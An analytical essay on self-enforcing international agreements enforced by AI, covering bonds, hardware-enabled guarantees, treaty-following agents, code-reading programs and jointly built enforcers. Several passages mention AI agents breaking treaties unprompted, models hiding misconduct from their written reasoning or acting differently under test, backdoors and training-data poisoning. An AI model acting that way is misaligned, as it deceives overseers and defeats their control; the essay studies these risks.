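# Self-enforcing agreements that hand enforcement and adjudication to AI systems

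## What is a self-enforcing agreement, and why would anyone hand its enforcement to AI?

An agreement is self-enforcing when it holds without an outside authority to enforce it. Either each party does better by complying, or a mechanism carries out the terms even if the parties later change their minds. Such agreements matter most where there are no courts or police, especially between states. AI systems could serve as the mechanism by watching for breaches, judging them and imposing penalties. Rivals could then make promises that nobody would believe today, but they would also hand over the decision to punish, which governments have mostly kept for themselves.

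### The commitment problem

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued because it gives them the power to make a promise. A lender has little reason to believe a borrower whom nobody can take to court. The threat of a lawsuit turns the borrower's word into a credible commitment, a promise others can believe because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

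Without a way to enforce them, good bargains can fail. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to talk. Once free, though, the prisoner would have reason to go to the police, and the kidnapper can foresee this. This is a commitment problem, in which an agreement that both sides prefer collapses because at least one of them could profit by breaking it later. Myerson recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that earlier game-theoretic work on cooperation had assumed such problems away.

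Political scientists use the idea to explain wars. Fighting destroys things, so both sides should prefer a settlement that divides the stakes as the war would have, without the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to reach one. Leaders may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so that each side misjudges the other. Or they may agree about the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. Fearon compares the second case to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

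Some invented numbers show how this works in Fearon's model. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, each state loses 0.1 by fighting, and a state wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if it strikes second. A surprise attack is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to either state. A peaceful division would have to give each at least 0.6 to remove the temptation to attack, but there is only 1 to share. An even split would give each 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 each can expect from a war they both start at once, but neither can trust the other to stick to it because a surprise attack is worth more.

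Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that as long as fighting is costly, some agreement exists that both sides prefer to it, even when the thing in dispute cannot be divided. The difficulty is that they cannot commit to the agreement. This problem is worst when power shifts quickly and by a lot, because a state that will soon be much stronger cannot bind itself today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the race for artificial superintelligence and emphasizes the commitment problem more than bluffing.

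Enforcement would not prevent every war. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone often rule out every workable bargain, since the European leaders of July 1914 had been living at peace with the same military technology. Some wars also start from misjudgements that a penalty clause would not correct. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty.

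### Two states and an air-defence rule

Suppose two rival states agree to keep a human officer in charge of air-defence decisions. A fully automatic system reacts faster, so a state that drops the rule while the other keeps it gains an edge. If both drop it, the edge cancels out and both live with the chance that a software error starts a war. Treaty terms of this sort are under discussion. CSET's *AI Verification*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, names limits on the decisions AI may make, including the decision to use force, as one possible form of AI arms control. In points, the outcomes look like this:

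| | State B keeps the rule | State B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the rule** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **State A drops the rule** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by dropping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. A gets more by dropping the rule either way, and B faces the same numbers. So both drop the rule and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty does not by itself change any number in the table.

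### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when complying is each side's best choice. Telser (1980) writes in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* that a party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. The parties judge violations for themselves, and their only remedy, according to Telser's 1987 book chapter of the same title, is to end the agreement.

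The air-defence rule can pass this test if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose each state values a point next year at a fraction *d* of a point now. A state that drops the rule gains 2 points this year. The other state then drops it too, so from next year on the first state gets 1 point a year instead of 3, a loss worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. The loss exceeds the gain whenever *d* is above one half. Two states that value the future this much, and that notice a breach within the year, will keep the rule without an outside enforcer.

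Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that treaties have to be self-enforcing, because states join them voluntarily and nobody can force a state to comply. A third party able to enforce a bargain could sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but states have no such third party and have to rely on each other for enforcement. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) describes how this can work. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after World Trade Organization panels ruled against it. The European Union then prepared tariffs for December 2003 on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due. The Kyoto Protocol on climate gave its members no comparable reason to comply,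 and Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above its target.

Mutual retaliation becomes weaker, though, as the number of parties grows. Both models in Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, imply that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. Fearon also points out that repetition doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who is cheated may not survive to retaliate, and air defence is uncomfortably close to that case.

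Engineers use the word differently, calling an agreement self-enforcing when a mechanism executes its terms. Szabo (1996), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as a set of promises in digital form, together with the protocols through which the parties perform them, and named the vending machine as its primitive ancestor. A buyer puts in coins, and a simple device releases the product and the change. The seller does not need to be present or know anything about the buyer. Someone could break the machine open, but this is unprofitable as long as the till holds less than the break-in would cost. Szabo added that the word "smart" did not imply artificial intelligence. Today a smart contract is usually a program on a blockchain, which is a transaction record that many computers maintain jointly. The program holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met.

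*Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) compares such a program to a ticket machine, which can only pay out money already inside it. A smart contract likewise cannot take money from a treasury, so each state would have to pay in beforehand. The contract also processes only information on the blockchain, so someone both sides trust has to report the breach. Lehmann concludes that this leaves much less automatic enforcement than enthusiasts expect.

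A bond is an asset that a party deposits in advance and forfeits if it is found in breach. Suppose each state puts a bond worth *b* points behind the air-defence rule, and assume for now that the enforcer, the system that imposes the penalty, catches every breach and never punishes a state that complied. A state that drops the rule alone now gets 5 − *b*, against 3 for keeping it, so keeping it is better if *b* is above 2. If the other state has already dropped the rule, dropping it too brings 1 − *b*, against 0 for keeping it, so a bond above 1 is enough. With a bond of 2.5, each state therefore does best to keep the rule whatever it expects the other to do. A bond of 1.5 fails, because a state whose rival complies would still get more by cheating (3.5 against 3). Schelling does the same calculation for a player who attaches a penalty to breaking a commitment. In that example too, the penalty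 has to be greater than 2, and a smaller one doesn't change the player's behaviour.

The engineers' device can produce the economists' result by taking money from a party that breaches, since the prospect of losing the money makes compliance the better choice. A mechanism can also obstruct a breach without changing incentives, as a lock does. Szabo calls measures that make the breach itself expensive proactive, and those that respond to a breach, such as a court judgment, reactive.

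Schelling counts the exchange of hostages as an ancient version of a bond. Bonds have a weakness, which is that the parties fix them in advance, while the temptation to cheat can grow. If a crisis raised the value of a faster air defence from 5 points to 9, the bond would have to exceed 6. Outside coercion may also damage existing cooperation. Studies of individual contracts give some evidence that sanctions crowd out self-enforcement in the economists' sense, and Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, explore whether the same could happen between states.

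### Monitoring, adjudicating and penalising

In Telser's agreements, no outsider determines violations, assesses damages or imposes penalties. An automatic agreement has to provide for all of this, which involves three jobs: monitoring what the parties do, adjudicating whether their conduct breaks a term, and penalising or blocking breaches. AI can contribute to all three, but not equally.

The need is plainest in monitoring. Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to a September 2026 analysis by Uppsala University. When two states do verify compliance, they nearly always inspect each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 58 such cases among 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements. Some monitoring is already continuous and remote. A June 2026 Uppsala University study cites the cameras and seals that the International Atomic Energy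 Agency keeps running at declared nuclear sites, and the 337 facilities that monitor for nuclear tests. AI could read far more of this data than human analysts can. Annett (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, lists pattern recognition and anomaly detection among its strengths.

Compliance with the air-defence rule would be harder to verify than compliance with a limit on missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron signatures to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts that kind of measurement with confirming how a military AI model will behave. Better analysis also has a drawback for the side under inspection. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign-policy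 site, improved AI analytics raise the chance of detection but also let an inspector infer more about things outside the agreement.

Ordinary software is worst at adjudicating. A vending machine needs no judge, because the only issue is whether the coins add up to the price. But a term like "a human officer in charge" needs interpretation, because it could be read to include an officer who has two seconds to veto a launch, or one who approves every recommendation the system makes. Even plain code raises such difficulties. According to a review in Jotwell, the central point of Gregory Klass's *How to Interpret a Vending Machine* is that smart contracts embedded in legal relationships need interpretation. An AI adjudicator could read logs, testimony and the treaty text together, and rule in time for the ruling to matter.

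An AI enforcer might also be harder to talk out of enforcing the agreement. Schelling advises anyone making a threat to leave as little discretion as possible in carrying it out, because once the threat has failed, both sides would like to avoid the mutual damage. A judge with no stake in the outcome does not share that wish. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, imagines roughly this kind of arbitrator for bargains between AI systems. The parties would build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it, and it would probably have no goals beyond checking commitments. Leskelä doubts that the gains would always cover the cost of running it. Annett rejects machine judges for weapons treaties altogether, and holds that AI can support human judgment on compliance but cannot replace it.

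Penalties often don't require AI, since a few lines of code can forfeit a bond. But AI could make penalties faster and more proportionate, because a system that rules on conduct continuously could charge a little for each small breach. Schelling thought a threat divided into small steps was more credible than a single drastic one. Delay can weaken deterrence, and Barrett suspects that the United States broke the trade rules over steel partly because retaliation takes so long to arrive. But the delay also gave President Bush time to back down before the European tariffs took effect, which an instant penalty would not have done.

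A stronger ability to commit can also be harmful. Leskelä notes that it makes both threats and promises more usable, since a state can use it to bind itself to an ultimatum as well as to a fair treaty.

In the air-defence agreement, two states want a human to decide when to fire, but they enforce this by letting an AI decide when to punish violations. People who fear gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them, have reason to ask whether this gives up the control that the agreement was meant to protect. It is also unclear whether the two states can still revise the terms. A promise binds only if the promiser cannot easily take it back, so any procedure for changing the rule is also a possible way out of it. But a rule with no such procedure risks lock-in, where some feature of society becomes very unlikely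 to change for a very long time.

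## How can money, chips and AI agents be made to carry out an agreement?

An automatic enforcer can act only on things it controls. Two states that want their air-defence rule to enforce itself could deposit money in escrow, install chips that block certain computations, deploy AI agents that will not break the treaty, or leave the decision to programs that read each other's code. States have used escrow deposits for decades. The other three methods exist mainly as proposals and laboratory experiments.

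### Money held in advance

In 2020 the political scientist Bernhard Reinsberg argued that smart contracts could give states penalties that take effect without the offender's cooperation, which international law cannot do. Rangeley and Mignano made a similar case in 2024 and suggested non-aggression treaties as one use. Reinsberg conceded that a blockchain does no better than ordinary international law where a treaty needs something done in the physical world.

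Lehmann replied by working out how two states on the brink of war would build such a treaty. Since the money has to be paid in beforehand and someone trusted has to report a breach, the treaty amounts to an escrow account, a deposit held until agreed conditions are met. Reinsberg had suggested that prediction markets or internet-connected sensors could do the reporting. Lehmann answered that traders can manipulate the markets, and that whoever runs the sensors becomes the trusted third party. So even if payment is automatic, someone still has to establish that a breach occurred.

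States have used escrow without a blockchain. Under the Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran, Iran deposited the equivalent of $3.95 billion in 2024 money. In 2003 Libya deposited $4.6 billion, also in 2024 money, with a Swiss bank to end sanctions over the bombing of Pan Am flight 103. Both deposits settled claims about past events. A bond backing the air-defence rule would have to stay untouched for years in case of a breach that might never happen. Lehmann leaves open why states have not used escrow more often.

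Moving the deposit to a blockchain means holding it in cryptocurrency, whose price swings. A bond of 2.5 points was enough to protect the air-defence rule, but if the currency lost more than a fifth of its value, the bond would fall below 2 and states would again gain by cheating. They would therefore have to deposit more than they would in dollars. They would also have to mine or buy the currency. In 2024 the Bitcoin network created about 450 coins a day, worth some $30 million. Lehmann estimates that a state supplying a tenth of the network's computing power would need about three and a half years to earn $4 billion. Buying is quicker (Tesla reported buying $1.5 billion of Bitcoin in a single quarter), but states must also expect to be able to sell such amounts later.

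A token pegged to the dollar would avoid most of the price risk, but a company would again have power over the money. *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models* (Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of the terms of service of USDC, one such token, which let the issuer block transfers to and from particular addresses. A government with authority over the issuer could therefore freeze the treaty's deposit. The treaty would then lose what Lehmann considers the main advantage of the blockchain version, that the funds lie outside every state's jurisdiction.

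Lost or stolen keys are a further weakness. A private key, a secret number that nobody can reset, controls each account. If a state loses its key, the program would send any compensation to an account that nobody can open. If the third party that reports breaches loses its key, it can no longer report them, and the bond stops deterring anybody. Anyone who stole that party's key could send the money to either state.

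The code can also be wrong. In June 2016 a programming error in a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain let a thief take cryptocurrency worth $50 million. The Ethereum community then rolled back the transaction history to undo the theft. Most depositors would welcome that, but the rollback showed that a supposedly automatic contract still depends on the people who run the network.

AI might help to write the code. Wijayakoon and colleagues had four language models from 2024 turn five legal contracts into 20 smart contracts. With two lawyers, they mapped the sequences of events that each legal contract allowed and checked how many of those sequences the code reproduced. All the models wrote valid code, but how closely it matched the legal contract varied widely, and larger models generally did better. The researchers recommended using the output as a starting point, under strict review.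 Today's models write far better code, but a treaty program that runs without errors could still do something the states never agreed to.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe another source of discretion. Whoever adds transactions to a blockchain decides their order and can see them before they take effect. On financial blockchains, operators already profit by placing their own trades just before or after other people's. In a smart treaty, an operator friendly to one state might see a breach report before it takes effect and try to delay it. Sun and colleagues also warn that penalising cheats after the event works poorly when the payoff from cheating can be extreme. A surprise attack that wins a war has that kind of payoff.

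### Chips that refuse to run

Hardware can block a breach instead of imposing a financial penalty for it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a small guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to the chips that run advanced AI. The processor monitors how the owner uses the main chip, and the enclosure protects both chips from tampering. The processor checks each job the owner submits against a set of rules and lets it run only if it complies. The rules might cap the size of a training run or require a model to pass a safety test before anyone can use it.

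The guarantees are flexible because the rules can change after the chip leaves the factory. In an agreement between rivals, the chip would accept new rules only if they carried cryptographic signatures from several parties, so neither state could loosen them alone. The design would be open source so that both states could inspect it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes agreements in which the chips only help to verify compliance from those in which they enforce the rules themselves. When chips only help to verify compliance, governments still decide how to respond to a breach, whereas chips that enforce the rules carry out a response that the people who wrote and signed those rules have already chosen.

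To enforce the air-defence rule, a chip could block the launch software unless an officer's key had signed the order. The signature would not show whether the officer had thought about the order or had just left the key plugged in. The chip also cannot control computing done on other hardware. A state could keep older chips without guarantee processors, and an air-defence system may not need many. And because the state holds its own chips, its engineers would have years to try to defeat the enclosures.

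Some of the underlying technology is already on the market. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety platform that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in September 2026. The platform confines each AI agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. But the organisation that deploys an agent would normally set these limits itself, while a treaty needs limits that the owner of the hardware cannot lift.

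Cryptography can verify what a computer has run without locking the hardware, by producing a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular output. In 2023, according to Sun and colleagues, such proofs could handle models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, at 10 to 20 times the normal running time. That delay would hardly be acceptable in an air-defence system, since speed is the reason for automating it.

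### AI agents that obey a treaty

A state could also constrain the agents that run on its chips rather than the chips themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed law-following AI agents, which are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law. They thought this mattered most where agents take over the work of government officials. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, extends the idea to relations between states. A treaty-following agent carries out its state's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty the state has designated.

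The proposal responds to the risk that AI agents will make treaties easier to break. A government that wants to break a treaty today needs people to do it, and some of them may refuse, tell a journalist or fear prosecution. An agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to the law provides none of these checks. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people who delegated tasks to machines found ways to get them to cheat without explicitly asking. When people did ask outright, machines complied far more often than human agents did. An agent indifferent to the law might even break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its state. Rival governments could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, so even a state that meant to comply would struggle to prove it.

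The article outlines a decision procedure for models that reason in writing before they act. Suppose a commander orders the air-defence agent to switch to a faster mode, in which an officer has two seconds to veto each launch. The agent would first check whether the order raises an issue under the treaty, and find the clause that requires a human officer in charge. It would then consider the plausible readings of that clause. If the meaning was still unclear, it could consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body set up under the treaty. Finally, it would estimate how likely the new mode is to breach the treaty, and refuse the order if the risk exceeded a threshold, which the treaty itself might define.

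The same agent therefore does the monitoring, judging and blocking, and it belongs to the state it is supposed to restrain. There is no penalty, because if the agent works, no breach occurs.

The legal form is mostly conventional. Two or more states would conclude a written treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and each would ensure that its agents followed it. The agents would not be parties to the treaty and would owe no duties under it. The text would constrain their design, much like the written principles that AI companies already train their models to follow. Because agents can search very long documents quickly, the treaty could also be far more detailed than usual, with separate obligations even for individual military bases or undersea cables. But negotiators might not want that much detail, because they run out of time and can sometimes agree only on something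 vague.

If the agent breaks the treaty anyway, it isn't clear that anyone is legally responsible, because international law has no general rule that makes a state responsible for what its machines do. *Treaty-Following AI* rejects making the agents international legal persons, since that would distance the state from the breach. It proposes instead to attribute an agent's acts to the state that deploys it, under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of those who depend on it completely or act under its effective control, and an agent that runs on the state's computers and follows its instructions arguably meets both tests. States could remove doubt by accepting responsibility in the treaty itself.

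One obstacle is the Commission's own commentary, which states that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". The article interprets "some" broadly, since people still configure, deploy and instruct the agents, but other lawyers disagree. In practice, a clever agent might also reason that a treaty between states does not bind it, because it is neither a state nor a recognised organ of one. The simplest remedy is a clause that names the agents the treaty covers.

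Blycha and colleagues find a similar gap in ordinary commerce. Existing technical protocols can show that somebody authorised an agent to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it does there. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person. While the agent works, software would check its actions against its legal terms, and its authority could be revoked.

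A treaty-following agent could interpret a treaty by the rules that human lawyers use. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty in practice, and other relevant rules of international law. States may instead agree to give terms special meanings, and the article suggests that they could write their own rules of interpretation and appoint a body to settle disputes.

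It is less clear whose side the agent should take when a term is vague. It could look for the best reading, as a neutral judge would, or for a defensible reading that suits its government, as a foreign ministry's lawyers do. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that states would not want agents that ignored their interests altogether. But each state's air-defence agent might then adopt its own definition of an officer "in charge", and each would report that it was complying.

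A state could also tamper with the evidence agents use. The article describes the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what language models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. A similar campaign could spread false accounts of how the parties had applied a treaty. Agents could defend against this by relying only on authenticated records.

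The article acknowledges technical doubts. In a 2025 moot court competition, judges gave AI-written legal arguments average to superior marks without knowing their origin, but still found the substantive analysis weak. A more serious concern is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned models about customary international law, the models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning revealed that they had done a general literature search instead. Training can make this worse. When researchers penalised models for openly planning misconduct, the models learned to leave the plan out of their written reasoning. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

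States could test agents until both sides accept the results, even if neither understands how the agents reach their decisions. The article compares this to relying on human judges, whose minds we cannot read either. But each state would still have to verify that its rival was running the agent that passed the tests, with the same instructions. More skilful legal reasoning would not settle whether an agent can be trusted, because a very capable agent could write justifications too sophisticated for its reviewers to fault. The article considers current agents too brittle for the scheme and recommends that independent human experts keep the final say on interpretation.

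Even an AI agent that followed the treaty perfectly would restrain only itself. A state could give the forbidden task to a person, or to another department's agent that does not follow the treaty. The number of agents the treaty covers may matter as much as how well they interpret it.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004) showed how two parties could cooperate without a deposit, a judge or even a shared text. Each party submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no party can do better by replacing only its own.

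Suppose each state in the air-defence example lets a program decide whether to keep the rule, and both submit this one: if the other program is identical to this one, keep the rule; otherwise, drop it. The programs match, so both states keep the rule and get 3 points each. If State A submits anything else, State B's program drops the rule. State A then gets 1 point if it also drops the rule and 0 if it keeps it. Neither state can gain by submitting a different program, even if they play only once. Retaliation between states works only if they expect to meet again and care enough about the future.

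Requiring an exact code match is fragile, because one extra space would end the cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can cooperate even if different engineers wrote them. In theory, programs of this general kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone. Searching for proofs is rarely practical with real software, so the paper suggests using language models to interpret the other side's code approximately.

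All this assumes that the program a state discloses is the one that controls its weapons. Few armed forces would publish their air-defence software to prove it. Sun and colleagues expect that parties with secrets would instead ask a mediator to vouch for their code. They also expect that the mediator would have a reason to take bribes, because no single participant could prove that the mediator had lied.

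### Experiments with AI agents

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every label in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These results are impressive for models from 2025, but a state would want higher accuracy before relying on them for its air defence.

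In a second experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other and could rewrite them over ten rounds after reading their opponent's previous code. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected the other side's code most in the first round. After that they mostly responded to how the other side had played, so much of the cooperation probably came from ordinary reciprocity. The researchers also simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of either cooperative or deceptive agents could last. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their own score displaced both types.

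Contracts have had clearer effects. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which each player gains by defecting, or letting the others down. With nothing to support cooperation, the recent models nearly always defected. The study compared several remedies, including contracts and mediation. For contracts, each agent proposed payments that would depend on the players' moves, the agents voted on the proposals, and the winner took effect if everyone accepted it. For mediation, agents could let a third party choose their moves according to a plan published in advance. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 per cent (everyone defects) to 100 per cent (everyone cooperates).

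| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% |
| Reputation, with a detailed history of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with a simpler history | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models spread. Repetition, mediation and contracts each brought it close to full cooperation, compared with 2 per cent without a mechanism. This suggests that self-interested agents can recognise a useful commitment when offered one.

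The payments work much like the bond in the air-defence example. Suppose a state that drops the rule has to pay the other 2.5 points. State A then does better by keeping the rule, whatever State B does. If State B keeps it, State A gets 3 by keeping it and 2.5 by dropping it. If State B drops it, State A gets only the 2.5 in compensation by keeping it, but 1 by dropping it, because the two payments cancel out.

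*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) examines how the form of a contract matters. Two copies of the same model crossed a small board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. On some boards, neither could reach its goal without chips that only the other had. The players could promise to pay for each other's steps later, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, players failed to keep 32 per cent of them, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate for individual models ranged from 1 to 94 per cent.

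The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before they moved. In one version, software turned the agreed terms into code and transferred the chips automatically, and a player that could not deliver scored zero. In another, the terms stayed in ordinary language, and a separate AI model read the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covered a move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached their goals in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language.

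Wyse and colleagues found the AI judge's rulings highly accurate, so judging errors probably don't explain that last figure. The two kinds of contract also covered about the same number of steps, and on average neither covered enough for both players to finish. Players with coded contracts went on trading to fill the gap, but players with contracts in ordinary language proposed about half as many further deals and nearly always cited the contract when they turned one down. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as if it were complete. Most of the models played each board only once under each type of contract, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

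The benefits were also uneven. On boards where one player could manage alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A powerful state might reasonably doubt that it would gain from signing. In another version, players could promise each other a share of their final points, and on 39 per cent of these unequal boards only one player was promised anything.

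In both studies, enforcement never failed, because the researchers' software moved the points and chips. States are not subject to any such software, so these experiments show what agents do once enforcement exists but provide little evidence about how rivals could create it.

### What each mechanism can bind

| | What it binds | Who monitors and judges | What follows a breach | Where people keep discretion |
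|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bond** | Money already deposited | A third party that both states trust | The program pays out the deposit | In the finding of breach, and among those who run the blockchain |
| **Chips** | Computing on the fitted chips | A guarantee processor, using rules written in advance | The chip refuses the work | Among those who sign rule changes, and in the use of other chips |
| **Treaty-following AI** | The conduct of the agents covered | The agent, perhaps guided by an arbitral body | The agent refuses the order | In the choice of which agents to deploy |
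| **Programs that read each other** | The decisions left to the programs | Each program, by reading the other | The other program stops cooperating | In whether to let the program decide at all |

Only the bond covers human conduct. If an officer approves every launch without looking, a trusted third party could find a breach and the state would lose its deposit, whereas a chip would only check that the signature was valid. But a bond can't block a breach, and a government that expects to win a war may be happy to lose the deposit. Chips and treaty-following agents can block a forbidden act, but only if the state uses them for it. Programs that read each other's code need the least outside help but require the most openness. If one side drops the rule, the other's only penalty is to drop it too, which in air defence would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to remove.

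Each mechanism could fill gaps left by the others. A chip might confirm that the agent in charge of air defence is the treaty-following one that both states tested, while a state could forfeit a bond if the officers around that agent broke the treaty. The two states would still need to agree on who reports breaches, who signs changes to the chips' rules and who trains the agents. Neither would want its rival to do any of these jobs, which is one reason to consider an enforcer that they build together.

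## Could rivals build an AI together to enforce their agreement?

In the most ambitious form of the idea, rival states jointly train an AI whose only task is to uphold their settlement, and some versions give it weapons. The states would then have to trust this AI instead of each other's agents, chips or judges, but nobody yet has a reliable way to establish that an AI deserves that much trust.

### Arbitrators and armed enforcers

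Leskelä separates two jobs that a jointly built system might do. An arbitrator checks whether a party sincerely intends to keep a promise and tells the others. An enforcer punishes a party that breaks a promise. The arbitrator should be easier to accept, because a party only has to believe that it will gain from being able to make credible promises. An enforcer needs power over everyone, and Leskelä does not count a world with an enforcer as one of several independent powers.

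In the air-defence example, an arbitrator could examine the software State A uses, but it couldn't examine the minds of State A's ministers in the same way.

Software problems could also make a jointly built arbitrator unworkable. Leskelä expects advanced AI systems to be as messy inside as brains, so an arbitrator would need far more computing power than the systems it examines, and nobody knows how much more. Years of work on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, had left most of its workings unexplained. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on indirect signs, such as a system's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The parties would also have to pay to keep expanding it as they improved, and this might cost more than they gained from better promises, unless they settled the most valuable bargains early and then no longer needed it.

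Eric Neyman's 2025 proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, goes much further. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a minimal government that only keeps the peace. Neyman's watchman would be a superintelligence that prevents invasions, large bioterror attacks and the construction of rival superintelligences. If it detected Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring people.

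The United States and China would first negotiate a written statement of the AI watchman's duties. They would then observe the AI's training closely enough to rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The proposal assumes that researchers have already basically worked out how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Neyman suggests that if the two countries could not trust a single system, each might build its own. The Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. Neyman leaves open what would happen if the systems disagreed about an invasion of Taiwan. Because both would be armed, their dispute would look a lot like the rivalry they were meant to end.

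### The argument of *Freeing Thucydides*

*Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 essay, argues that rivals may well build an enforcer of this kind. The report *AGI and Lock-in* had stated the idea earlier. The essay's title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it can still win. The essay expects competition for control of the future to end in one of two ways. One actor may outgrow the others. If the outcome stays uncertain, the rivals will do better to let AIs negotiate a settlement under which all the rivals give up their military power.

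The argument starts from Fearon and Powell's claim that some settlement is nearly always better for both sides than war. According to the essay, this holds even if the two sides' goals are incompatible, because they can draw lots. Suppose States A and B both want a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. A lottery for the whole prize with the same odds is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer it. The essay makes an exception for parties that value each other's losses for their own sake, but describes this case as far-fetched.

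Disagreement about the odds is a more ordinary obstacle. If A puts its chance of winning a war at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.5, A expects 0.8 from war and B expects 0.4. No lottery can satisfy both, because their chances of winning it would have to add up to at least 1.2. The essay's proposed solution is a trusted AI that could receive and verify each side's secrets, but the rivals would then need the AI before they had a settlement for it to enforce.

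According to the essay, rivals lack an enforcer that can detect and punish defection. Within countries the state does this job, and states have sometimes created an enforcer over themselves. The American states handed military power to a federal government, and members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for enforced cooperation. These precedents are less reassuring than they look, because the American union went through a civil war and the EU has no army to compel a member.

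One reader of Neyman's proposal doubted that a lack of enforcement is what prevents states from making agreements. The reader argued that states could already threaten a nuclear attack on anyone who breaks an agreement, and that they don't because they do not know what they want to commit to. This is a fair point about large, vague settlements, but it applies less well to the air-defence rule, because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a two-second veto.

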